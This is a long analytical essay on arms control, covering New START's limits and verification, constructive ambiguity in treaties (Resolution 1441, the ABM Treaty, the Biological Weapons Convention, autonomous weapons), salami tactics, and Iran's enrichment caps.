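The treaty ended because Japan would no longer accept a smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States, not because of overweight cruisers. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Burns, in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, observes that before the nuclear era, negotiators concentrated on the political disputes behind an arms race. The Washington conference had also produced agreements on China and the Pacific, but by 1934 Japan had conquered Manchuria and those agreements had broken down too.

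### Fifteen years of New START

New START is better evidence on measured limits because it combined precise numbers with inspections, which the naval powers lacked. Obama and Medvedev signed it in 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. A separate limit of 800 covered launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, which made it harder to keep a second force in reserve.

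Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes that each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* describes one kind, in which American inspectors visited a Russian base and confirmed by eye how many warheads were on a deployed missile. The two governments also exchanged full declarations of their forces twice a year and notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status, so inspectors arrived with a figure to check. By 2020 the two sides had carried out more than 300 inspections.

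The United States and Russia both declared that they had met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. Russia reported 1,444 warheads, 106 below the cap. The main dispute was about definitions. The United States had sealed some missile tubes on its submarines and converted some B-52 bombers to conventional use, and stopped counting them. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays Moscow's complaint that these conversions were illegitimate and left the United States 101 over the limit. The disputed items included 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers.

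No court or inspectorate could settle the matter. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2019) explains that American and Russian treaties left each party to judge the other's compliance and set up consultative bodies where they could ask questions. Russia raised concerns about the conversions for years but kept exchanging data, and in 2021 it agreed to extend the treaty for five years.

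New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Putin would not resume participation unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* records that the State Department called the suspension "legally invalid". In response, Washington withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors.

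Russia and the United States both said they would still keep to the central limits, and for almost three years they had a measured limit with hardly any verification. The State Department could judge Russian compliance only from intelligence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the department saw no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but in its report on 2024 it judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, adds that in three consecutive reports the department said it could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout the year.

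This result is tolerable by the military-significance standard. A few warheads above the 1,550 limit would not have changed the balance, and a large breakout would probably have been detected. But American confidence in the number was falling, and a government already inclined to leave the treaty could exaggerate a small doubt.

### Encroachment or a political break

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) points out that the treaty's text did not allow another extension. The United States and Russia could still have observed its limits informally. Putin offered in September 2025 to do so for a year, but the United States never formally replied. President Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). In Naharnet's *US urges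 new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China*, his under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, blames "serial Russian violations", growing stockpiles elsewhere and flaws in the treaty's design.

If Russia had worn the limit down in small steps, its warhead count would have crept past 1,550 while the treaty was working, and the Americans would have let each step go. But the only suspected excess was small and dates from the year after Russia suspended the treaty. The proven violations were of the inspection and data rules, and Russia announced them in a speech about Ukraine. The dispute over converted bombers and submarines comes closer to encroachment, but Russia tolerated it for five years. Both the verification and, later, the limit ended for political reasons.

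The figure of 1,550 began as a compromise, but ratification and years of use made it a focal point. Nobody in 2009 would have called it an obvious place to stop, yet by 2025 Putin could offer to keep "the central limits" and everyone knew which figures he meant. The Los Angeles Times mentions a report that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the same limits for at least six more months. A focal point helps governments that want a limit find one quickly, but it gave the United States little reason to accept a limit it no longer wanted.

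The first effects came quickly. RFE/RL reports that on 17 February an American official denied that the two countries had any "gentlemen's agreement" to respect the old caps. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) says the US Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. According to il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*, the Air Force said it was ready to add warheads to its land-based missiles and to return converted B-52s to nuclear duty if ordered. The article contrasts this with Russia's decision to stay within the old warhead limit. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, is more worried about the Russians. She warns in the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Russia could sprint ahead in loading extra warheads if the United States began to expand.

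Six months after the expiry, the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), cited a source who said that the two governments were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits.

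DiNanno's better argument was about scope. New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and all of China's, so by 2026 its limit did not cover the weapons the United States saw as the danger. A measured limit has an advantage here in principle, because negotiators can change it, but they would have to find figures that suit three countries with very different arsenals. The United States and Russia have more than 5,000 warheads each, and China, with about 600, says they must make substantial cuts before it accepts any cap. An equal limit anywhere near the old one would encourage China to build up to it. A lower limit for China would put it in the position Japan accepted in 1922 and rejected in 1934.

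## The case for leaving key terms undefined

Negotiators who cannot agree on a total ban or a numerical limit can sometimes still agree on a word if they leave it undefined. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, uses the term "peaceful purposes" without defining it. Defenders of such wording, which critics see as unfinished work, argue that the realistic alternative is often no agreement at all.

### What ambiguity buys

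In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Byers (2004) based his defence of ambiguity on Resolution 1441, a five-page text about Iraq's weapons that the United Nations Security Council adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002 after eight weeks of negotiation. The Council declared Iraq in "material breach" of earlier demands to disarm and warned of "serious consequences", but left out the words "all necessary means", which it traditionally uses to authorise force. If inspectors reported a further failure, the Council would meet to consider the situation. The British government argued that the Council had to consider the situation but did not have to decide anything, so Britain could go to war without a second vote, but France and Russia disagreed.

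Byers, an international lawyer, thought that both readings were plausible and that the members knew this when they voted. He cites press reports that the French ambassador in Washington privately urged American officials in February 2003 to stop seeking a second resolution and rely on their own interpretation of the first.

Each government got something from the wording. France and Russia got weapons inspectors back into Iraq and at least delayed the war. Britain got a legal argument to put to sceptical voters. Syria, which opposed a war but did not want to anger the United States, could vote yes without visibly giving in. Byers observes more generally that an ambiguous text lets deadlocked negotiators all claim victory at home and keep their positions for the next round.

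Byers also suggests that France and Russia were partly motivated by fear that the United States would otherwise justify the war purely as pre-emptive self-defence, which could have weakened the general rule against using force. An arguable authorisation limited the damage to that one war. He calls ambiguity "a legal safety valve that helps to buy time".

A broad term can also avoid the loopholes that a list leaves open. If a treaty bans twenty named germs, a weapons laboratory can work on one that isn't listed. A broad term can cover weapons that nobody has invented yet, and the parties can settle its meaning as cases come up.

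The United States and the Soviet Union left a key phrase undefined in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which forbade them to test ordinary air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode". The treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance, including situations that either side might consider ambiguous. In the 1970s the Americans noticed Soviet air-defence radars operating at a missile test range and raised the matter in the commission. The Soviet Union soon stopped, and in 1978 the two governments agreed on what "tested in an ABM mode" meant.

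### Accidents, choices and threats

Not all vague wording is constructive. Byers points out that delegates often have to settle complicated questions in a hurry and leave ambiguities that nobody intended. By contrast, the Security Council was deliberately ambiguous in Resolution 242, adopted after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The French version calls on Israel to withdraw from "the occupied territories", while the English version says only "from territories occupied", which arguably means some of them. Some delegates would accept only the French text and others only the English.

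*Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* (RealClearWorld, 2018) quotes the Russian political analyst Mikhail Troitskiy, who thinks ambiguity can do good if all sides knowingly accept it. They then know which question they have left open and can prepare for the argument. If the ambiguity is a drafting accident, they may discover it only when one party has already built something that another thought illegal.

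A government can also be ambiguous about its response to an act that everyone can identify. The United States has long declined to say whether it would fight to defend Taiwan, though nobody would need a definition to recognise an invasion. Chang Liao and Fang (2021) warned that replacing this "strategic ambiguity" with a clear commitment could rapidly escalate tensions with China.

Byers's main example, Iraq, resembles Taiwan because the Security Council's members largely agreed on what Iraq had to give up but argued about what could follow if it refused. Not all of his reasons for leaving the response open apply to leaving the prohibition open, because someone must also judge whether the parties to an arms control agreement are keeping it.

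### What an inspector cannot find

Suppose a treaty forbids "offensive" research, and inspectors visit 100 laboratories with full access to staff and records. The work is plainly permitted in 90 laboratories and plainly forbidden in two. In the other eight, one reading of "offensive" allows the work and another forbids it. An inspector who takes the lenient reading will report two breaches, and one who takes the strict reading will report ten. More visits or better instruments will not narrow the gap, because the inspectors already agree on what each laboratory is doing.

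Both inspectors and the governments that employ them may be honest. Byers thinks the United States tends to interpret legal texts by their purpose, while many other countries keep closer to the words. Each side in the Iraq dispute probably believed its reading, and no court had jurisdiction to choose between them. A dishonest government also benefits, because it can claim its weapons work is one of the disputed cases.

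Ambiguity can also favour powerful states. Byers concedes that the less clear a rule is, the more room they have to influence how others apply it. A weaker state may get the word it wanted into a treaty, only for a stronger state to decide what that word means.

The delay gained through ambiguity can also be short. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, four months after the vote on Resolution 1441, and Byers notes that the Council worded its next resolutions on Iraq much more tightly. He still defended the use of ambiguity in his updated argument, *Still agreeing to disagree* (2021). McLaughlin and Schmitt (2017), in *The need for clarity in international cyber law*, took the opposite view after a United Nations expert group failed to agree on rules for cyberspace. They accepted that legal ambiguity might tempt some states in the short term but thought it a poor strategic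 choice.

### The ABM Treaty and space lasers

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty so that neither would feel safe enough behind its defences to attack the other. Article V forbade them to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. Article II described an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

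The negotiators also considered weapons that did not yet exist, such as lasers. The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* includes Agreed Statement D, an addition to the treaty. It provided that if either side created systems using "other physical principles", limits on them "would be subject to discussion".

For thirteen years both governments took Article V to cover lasers in space as well as rockets. Then Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included space weapons. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed the testing and development of systems using new physical concepts and banned only their deployment.

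*ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) gives the legal argument for this broad reading. If Article II covered future technology, the rest of the treaty would restrict lasers in the same way as rockets, and Agreed Statement D would be superfluous. On this view, the statement must have been an exemption, and Article V applied only to the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972.

Defenders of the traditional reading replied that "currently" made the list in Article II a set of examples. They also thought that Agreed Statement D had a separate purpose, which was to stop either side from deploying lasers even at the fixed land sites where the treaty allowed each a few defences. The negotiating history strongly supports them. In December 1971 the American negotiator Raymond Garthoff reminded his Soviet counterparts that both sides recognised there could be future systems, then proposed the words "currently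 consisting of". The Soviets accepted the next day.

Even so, the day after the broadcast, Nitze told McFarlane in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that the legal question was "ambiguous". Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, wrote that the Soviet Union had resisted American attempts to control futuristic systems and had only reluctantly accepted a limit on deploying them. But he saw no need to use the broad reading yet, because the planned five-year, $26 billion programme fitted within the traditional one and he wanted to reassure Congress and the allies.

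The administration continued to claim that the broad reading was correct but kept its tests within the narrow reading. In a later memorandum, Nitze noted that the Pentagon had designed its next space experiment, Delta 181, under the narrow reading. The ambiguity therefore had little effect on what the United States tested in those years, though it had a large effect on the argument over future tests.

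Even the narrow reading would have left some questions open. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) complained in 1987 that the treaty gave inadequate guidance on what counted as a component "capable of substituting for" a missile, launcher or radar. Many of the planned American tests involved such components on a strict view, but none did on a looser one, so even an observer who watched every test might not have known whether it was legal.

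Reagan and Gorbachev dealt with the dispute at their Washington summit in December 1987 by agreeing on another ambiguous formula. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that they told their negotiators to draft a commitment to observe the treaty "as signed in 1972" while conducting research, development and testing "as required". This wording allowed Gorbachev to emphasise "as signed" while Reagan emphasised "as required". The rest of the formula, given in a January 1988 White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), limited the research, development and testing to what the treaty permitted.

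This was constructive ambiguity in Byers's sense, and it worked briefly. It kept the argument over lasers from spoiling the December summit, where the two leaders signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. But their negotiators never turned the formula into an agreement. The Clinton administration returned to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993, and the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002.

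The original ambiguity in Article V is a weaker argument for leaving terms undefined. Both governments had acted on the same reading since 1972, and American lawyers found a second reading only when their government wanted more freedom. A party to a treaty may therefore have to live with ambiguities it never knowingly accepted.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty had a much plainer rule about radars. A large early-warning radar can also help direct a missile defence and takes years to build, so Article VI allowed new ones only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. Anyone with a satellite photograph and a map could check both conditions.

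In 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), it was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and looked out over some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere, so the American charge depended partly on the radar's purpose. Nitze warned McFarlane that the United States needed a broad reading of the treaty's general intent to condemn the radar, but was relying on a narrow reading of separate sentences for its space lasers.

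Soviet officials privately found the rule clear enough. In a reference note of December 1986, the Soviet official Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inward. He added that the Americans were disputing the explanation about space. The Soviet leadership still went on bargaining. In November 1987, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and five other senior officials signed *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, which proposed mothballing the radar if the Americans did the same with theirs in Greenland and England. The Americans replied that they were only modernising old radars there.

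In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had "directly and openly" violated the treaty. *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reports that workers had begun to take it down by May 1990.

The clarity of the rule does not fully explain why Moscow gave way after denying the breach for six years. Its reforming leadership also wanted new arms agreements, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* describes an American statement that these would be "impossible" while the radar stood. But the plain wording gave the Americans a fixed demand, the demolition of the radar, which a dispute over the interpretation of Article V could not have given them. It also left the Soviet government with little to say once it stopped defending the cover story.

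The radar was also not very dangerous. Harold Brown, the former defence secretary, said in 1985 that it was an early-warning radar in the wrong place and no great threat to American security. The United States could have tolerated it if military significance had been the standard. Instead, the radar held up more important agreements because it conspicuously broke a clear rule.

### Germs and their purposes

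The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons by their purpose. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids equipment designed to use them in war. The convention doesn't list specific germs or set a permitted quantity in grams.

This wording is hard to avoid. Doctors need dangerous bacteria to make vaccines, and a few cells can multiply into a large stock within days, so neither a ban on anthrax nor a ten-gram limit would work well. The purpose test also accommodated genetic engineering without an amendment to the convention. The parties affirmed at their review conferences that the convention covered altered and artificial organisms too.

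But the convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused or an ally may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built up an enormous germ-weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

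The Soviet Union got away with producing anthrax by the tonne for weapons because outsiders could not see what it was doing, not because of the convention's wording, which made this illegal on any reading. A better test of the wording came in September 2001, when journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials called the work defensive because it helped them understand a threat. Some arms control experts thought the model was still a bomb, whatever its builders wanted to learn from it. The two sides disagreed about the law even though both knew the main facts.

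Weeks earlier, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention. It argued that these would not catch cheaters and might expose commercial secrets. When Russia accused the United States and Ukraine in 2022 of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, only China joined it in voting for a Security Council investigation. Most governments did not believe the charge, but the convention had no inspectors of its own to send.

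Iraq's experience suggests that inspectors can apply a purpose test if they have enough access. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, which used less than 200 kilograms a year. The inspectors could tell that this explanation was false without a treaty limit on growth medium, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced germs for weapons. But the Security Council had imposed the inspectors' powers on a defeated country, and few governments would accept them voluntarily.

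### "Meaningful human control"

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Diplomats have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Much of the debate has been about "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013.

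The phrase "meaningful human control" is attractive because few governments want to argue against it. It rules out an operator who approves targets with no idea what they are, but it does not specify how much the operator must know or how long the decision should take. The United States has preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2024 and 2025, the negotiators' drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines terms from both phrases and leaves governments to argue over the context.

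Flexible wording has helped the talks progress. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement before the review conference of November 2026, without deciding whether it should be legally binding. They left the central term flexible as well.

It is much harder to see how anyone could check compliance. A drone that waits for permission to fire and one that does not may be the same aircraft with different software. Anews points out that public information does not always establish how much people were involved in a particular attack. If investigators obtained the complete records and found that one operator had approved 60 targets in an hour, they would know that each decision took a minute on average, but not whether a minute was enough for meaningful control.

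Some advocates want to replace part of the phrase with firmer rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest (quoted in Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). A ban on targeting people is close to an all-or-none line, but "unpredictable" would need its own definition.

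The review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026. Negotiations ran past four in the morning, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and any of the convention's 128 parties could block a decision. The parties settled on a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

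Each camp could describe this outcome as it liked. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement". Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that she also acknowledged that people could see it as a disappointment. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Supporters of a treaty could still hope for one and opponents accepted no new restrictions, so the ambiguity has kept the negotiation going but has not limited any weapon so far.

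### When ambiguity is worth the cost

Leaving a term undefined does the least harm when everyone recognises the central cases and only the borderline ones are unclear. The nuclear test ban doesn't define "nuclear explosion", but nobody doubts that a ten-kiloton blast is one. A warhead full of anthrax is just as clearly a biological weapon. "Meaningful human control" has far fewer clear cases. Most governments would condemn a weapon under no human control, but a person usually switches the weapon on, and governments disagree about how much more control is necessary.

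Ambiguity also does less harm if the parties can settle hard cases before either has much to lose. The commission could define the disputed phrase because the Soviet Union could stop using a few radars in missile tests without giving up an important programme. By 1985 Reagan had committed a good deal of money and prestige to missile defence, and the argument over Article V had become an argument about whether to have the programme, which a commission of diplomats could not resolve.

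Parties that choose a purpose test over a number need more access to each other's facilities, because their inspectors have to judge what the equipment is for as well as count it. Governments often choose vague wording because they cannot agree on intrusive inspection, so they lack the evidence they would need to apply it. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in this position for half a century. It still gives honest governments a rule to follow and everyone else grounds to condemn an obvious breach, which is probably better than no convention, but it gives governments little reassurance that their rivals are complying.

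Finally, the parties need enough time to settle on a stricter reading before any of them can gain a dangerous lead under the lenient one. Otherwise, rivals would have to prepare for the lenient reading from the start, and the rule would restrain nobody. The negotiators of 1972 could leave some vagueness about lasers in space because neither country was close to having one that worked. The negotiators in Geneva have given themselves until 2028 to write rules for weapons whose autonomous functions are already causing concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

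## How small steps wear a limit down, and the case of Iran's enrichment

A party that wants to get past a limit can go slightly over it, wait to see whether anyone objects, and then go a little further. This is called salami tactics, a name that comes from Hungary. In the election of November 1945 the Smallholders' Party won 57% of the vote and the Communists 17%, but the Soviet army occupied the country and the Communists ran the interior ministry. The Communist leader, Mátyás Rákosi, pressed the Smallholders to expel their most anti-communist members, then the next most, and by 1949 voters had a single list of candidates to approve. *Salami Tactics*, an article by the political scientist Richard Maass, quotes Rákosi's claim that he had got his rivals to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

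Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War and joked that a child must have invented it. A parent tells a child not to go in the water, so the child sits on the bank with his feet in, which isn't quite "in" the water. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades a little, then goes deeper, and before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

A fait accompli is a limited gain that one side takes, without asking permission or making a threat, in the hope that the other will put up with it. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, describes three ways for an armed robber to get a wallet: shoot the owner and take it, demand it at gunpoint, or grab it and bet that the owner won't fight to get it back. The third is a fait accompli. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, treats salami tactics as a gradual kind of fait accompli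 and gives the example of North Korea's small attacks on South Korea, each of which seems designed to stay below the level at which the South and its American ally would retaliate.

### When small steps pay

Maass used a formal model to work out when a government should expect to get away with this. After the first slice, the rival must either live with the change or take on the burden of reversing it, so the rival, as defender, would now have to start any fight. He identifies five conditions that make the tactic attractive: retaliation would hurt the rival badly, the rival probably couldn't reverse the step anyway, the step demands little of the government taking it, the rival has little fear of further steps, and the government taking the step expects that more will be possible.

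The last two conditions conflict, because the tactic is most useful to a government that wants a great deal but works best if the rival thinks that government wants very little. Governments that use it therefore offer excuses, such as that a patrol strayed by mistake or that private citizens seized a town without orders. Maass notes that frequent or brazen steps undermine the tactic because they make the government look as though it will never be satisfied.

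One of his cases is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. American settlers near Baton Rouge rebelled in 1810, and President Madison annexed the area within weeks. American troops took Mobile in 1813, Andrew Jackson invaded further east in 1818, and Spain agreed in 1819 to cede the rest. Spain was too weak and too busy elsewhere to go to war over any one of these steps.

How often this happens depends on what one counts. Single grabs of territory are common. Maass cites Altman's finding that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by threatening a neighbour into giving it up. Altman also counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918, only one of which, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982, led to war.

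Long campaigns of slicing are much rarer. Altman's records of territorial gains since 1918 contain only a handful of cases in which one state repeatedly took land from another in a way that resembles salami slicing. They include Germany in the 1930s, China and India around 1960, Ecuador and Peru over many decades, and the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Maass calls the tactic common, but he counts patrols, fences and construction as well as captured land, and he doesn't require a second slice to succeed.

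The rarity could mean that most governments wanted only one slice. It could also mean that victims put up with one loss and prepare for the next, which makes the second slice harder to take. Either way, the rarity is a reason to doubt that a small breach of a limit usually starts a long series.

### Four weak points

Governments look for places where a rival's red line doesn't quite apply. In his dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) argued that lines with any of four weaknesses are especially vulnerable to a fait accompli.

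A line can be arbitrary, with nothing to distinguish the point just before it from the point just after. Schelling objected to measured limits mostly for this reason. A line can also be imprecise, as when President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union in September 1962 against putting "offensive" missiles in Cuba. The Soviet government, which was already shipping them, insisted that everything it sent was defensive.

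A line can be unverifiable, meaning nobody can prove a crossing. It can also be incomplete, leaving another route to the same result. In 1994, for example, North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and the plant that gave it plutonium for bombs. It kept them frozen for eight years but secretly bought equipment for enriching uranium, which can also be used in bombs.

All-or-none lines remove only the first of these weaknesses. "No offensive missiles" is imprecise and a ban on germ weapons is very hard to verify, though both are all-or-none. A measured limit can be precise and easy to check, and it can be part of a set that covers every route.

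States seem to exploit gaps in limits. Altman found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, meaning an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. He thinks the ambiguity makes a grab less likely to provoke a war. But many small islands are worth very little, which would discourage a war even if everybody agreed on who owned them.

### What a small breach gives away

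Small breaches are hard to answer partly because honest parties commit them too. The following invented figures illustrate how much this matters.

Suppose a government sees that its rival has gone over a limit. Responding would do the government 10 units of harm. Doing nothing would eventually do it 20 units of harm if the rival is an encroacher, who will keep going, and none if the rival is honest. Assuming a response always works, it is worth making only if the chance that the rival is an encroacher is more than 0.5, since 0.5 × 20 is 10.

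Before the breach, the government puts that chance at 0.3. It thinks an encroacher would commit a breach like this one with probability 0.9. If the limit is a number, an honest party might also go slightly over it, say with probability 0.4, because instruments drift and factories overshoot.

Among 1,000 such rivals, 270 of the 300 encroachers show the breach, as do 280 of the 700 honest parties. Encroachers therefore account for 270 of the 550 breaches, or 49%. The expected harm from doing nothing is 9.8, just under the cost of responding, so the government does not respond.

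If the limit is zero, honest parties rarely cross it by accident. At a probability of 0.02 each, 14 of the 700 do. Encroachers then commit 270 of the 284 breaches, or 95%, and the government responds.

| What the government sees | Chance that an honest party would show it | Chance that the rival is an encroacher | Does a response pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small overrun of a number | 0.4 | 49% | No |
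| A second overrun, unrelated to the first | 0.4 again | 68% | Yes |
| A small overrun of a number with room for error | 0.05 | 89% | Yes |
| A crossing from zero | 0.02 | 95% | Yes |

In the second row, a government that remembers the first overrun should respond to the next one, so slicing ought to stop quickly unless something else changes in the meantime. But the same faulty instrument might explain both overruns, in which case the second adds little evidence. Or the encroacher might use the time to raise the cost of responding. If the cost rises from 10 to 15, the government needs a probability above 0.75, and two overruns no longer provide it.

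The third row shows that a cap above zero can work nearly as well as zero. If negotiators set the cap comfortably above what an honest party needs and agree on how to measure it, a breach is hard to excuse.

All of this assumes that a response works. If it works only half the time, its expected benefit is no greater than the responder's own loss from using it, even when the rival is certain to be an encroacher, so a perfectly clear line doesn't help. A smaller penalty can help. If using it means a loss of 4 for the responder and it works half the time, it is worth using once the probability that the rival is an encroacher passes 0.4, so a single small overrun would be enough to justify it.

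### Iran and the first line at zero

Iran's nuclear programme is a good test because outsiders have tried both zero enrichment and numerical limits on it. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, using spinning machines called centrifuges. Most power stations need 3 to 5%, and bomb-makers usually want about 90%.

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. In October 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment, but the two sides soon disagreed over what the suspension covered. Iran kept making centrifuge parts because it held that this was not enrichment. In November 2004 the Europeans secured a longer list of suspended activities, which included making and assembling centrifuges and turning uranium into the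 gas that goes into them. Within days Iran asked to exempt 20 centrifuges for research. The Europeans refused and Iran backed down.

"No enrichment" could thus be sliced at the edges, like "no gas", but Iran did not get past it that way. It restarted uranium conversion in 2005, broke the inspectors' seals at Natanz in January 2006, and announced in April that it had enriched uranium to about 3.5%. The Security Council demanded that it stop and imposed sanctions in December 2006, but nobody used force.

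Under the model's figures, Iran's decision to start enriching uranium openly, when the limit was zero, should have settled most doubts about its intentions and brought a decisive response. Many governments concluded that Iran wanted at least the option of a bomb. But the United States was fighting in Iraq, and bombing Natanz would not have destroyed what Iranian engineers knew.

From then on, those who wanted zero enrichment had to get Iran to stop enriching, which is much harder than keeping it from starting. The Washington research institute CNAS (2013) argued that even dismantling every Iranian facility would not undo what Iran had learned, and that negotiators should aim for limits they could verify.

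### Obama's line and Netanyahu's line

American and Israeli leaders drew different lines further along. President Obama said he would not let Iran acquire a nuclear weapon. According to Carnegie Endowment (2012), his administration had not defined "acquisition", but had indicated that enriching to 90% could be a sign of it. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to deny Iran the capability to make a weapon, which it would have much sooner than the weapon itself.

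Hymans and Gratias defended Obama's version. They argued that Iran was very unlikely to build an arsenal without testing it, as Israel is thought to have done, so a test explosion would give it away. A test is a highly conspicuous line, but Iran could first make enough material for several bombs and hide it, which Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, considers the strongest objection. After a test, other countries would be certain that Iran had crossed the line but would no longer know where to find the uranium.

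So the clearest line came too late to be much use. Lebovic also points out that Israel had practical reasons to want an earlier one. It had fewer tanker aircraft than the United States and no bombs that could reach deeply buried plants, so it would lose its chance to attack before the United States did.

In 2010 Iran began enriching some uranium to nearly 20%, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor. On 27 September 2012 Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. According to the Washington Institute, the line represented a stock of this near-20% uranium large enough to make one weapon after further enrichment. Analysts generally put the amount at about 240 kg of uranium gas.

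Iran stayed under the limit. By November 2013 it had produced about 410 kg in all but had turned much of that into solid oxide for reactor fuel, and only about 196 kg remained as gas. If the line was meant to keep the gas below the limit, it worked. It was precise, and international inspectors published the figure every three months.

It was also incomplete. Between August 2012 and November 2013, Iran went from fewer than 12,000 installed centrifuges to more than 19,000, some of them a faster type. Lebovic observes that more centrifuges were at least as threatening as a bigger stock of 20% uranium, because they could eventually supply a large arsenal. He also warns that a government that announces a line invites its rival to "snuggle up" to it. Iran could do that and still shorten the time it would need to make a bomb.

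### The caps of 2015

In July 2015 Iran and six powers agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it. It had to cut its centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, of which roughly 5,000 could enrich, and let inspectors follow the material from the mine onwards. In return, the other governments would lift their nuclear-related sanctions.

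The 300 kg limit applied to uranium gas, and that much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium. At 3.67% enrichment, 7.4 kg of that is uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sent the inspectors, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its rough measure of the amount needed for a first bomb. A stockpile at the limit therefore held less than a third of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb, and it would have had to be enriched much further before it could be used in one.

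Neither cap would have been much use alone. With only the 3.67% limit, Iran could have piled up tonnes of uranium and enriched them quickly later. The 300 kg limit by itself would have allowed it to keep a smaller amount close to weapons grade. Together with the limit on centrifuges, the caps meant Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, a period known as the breakout time.

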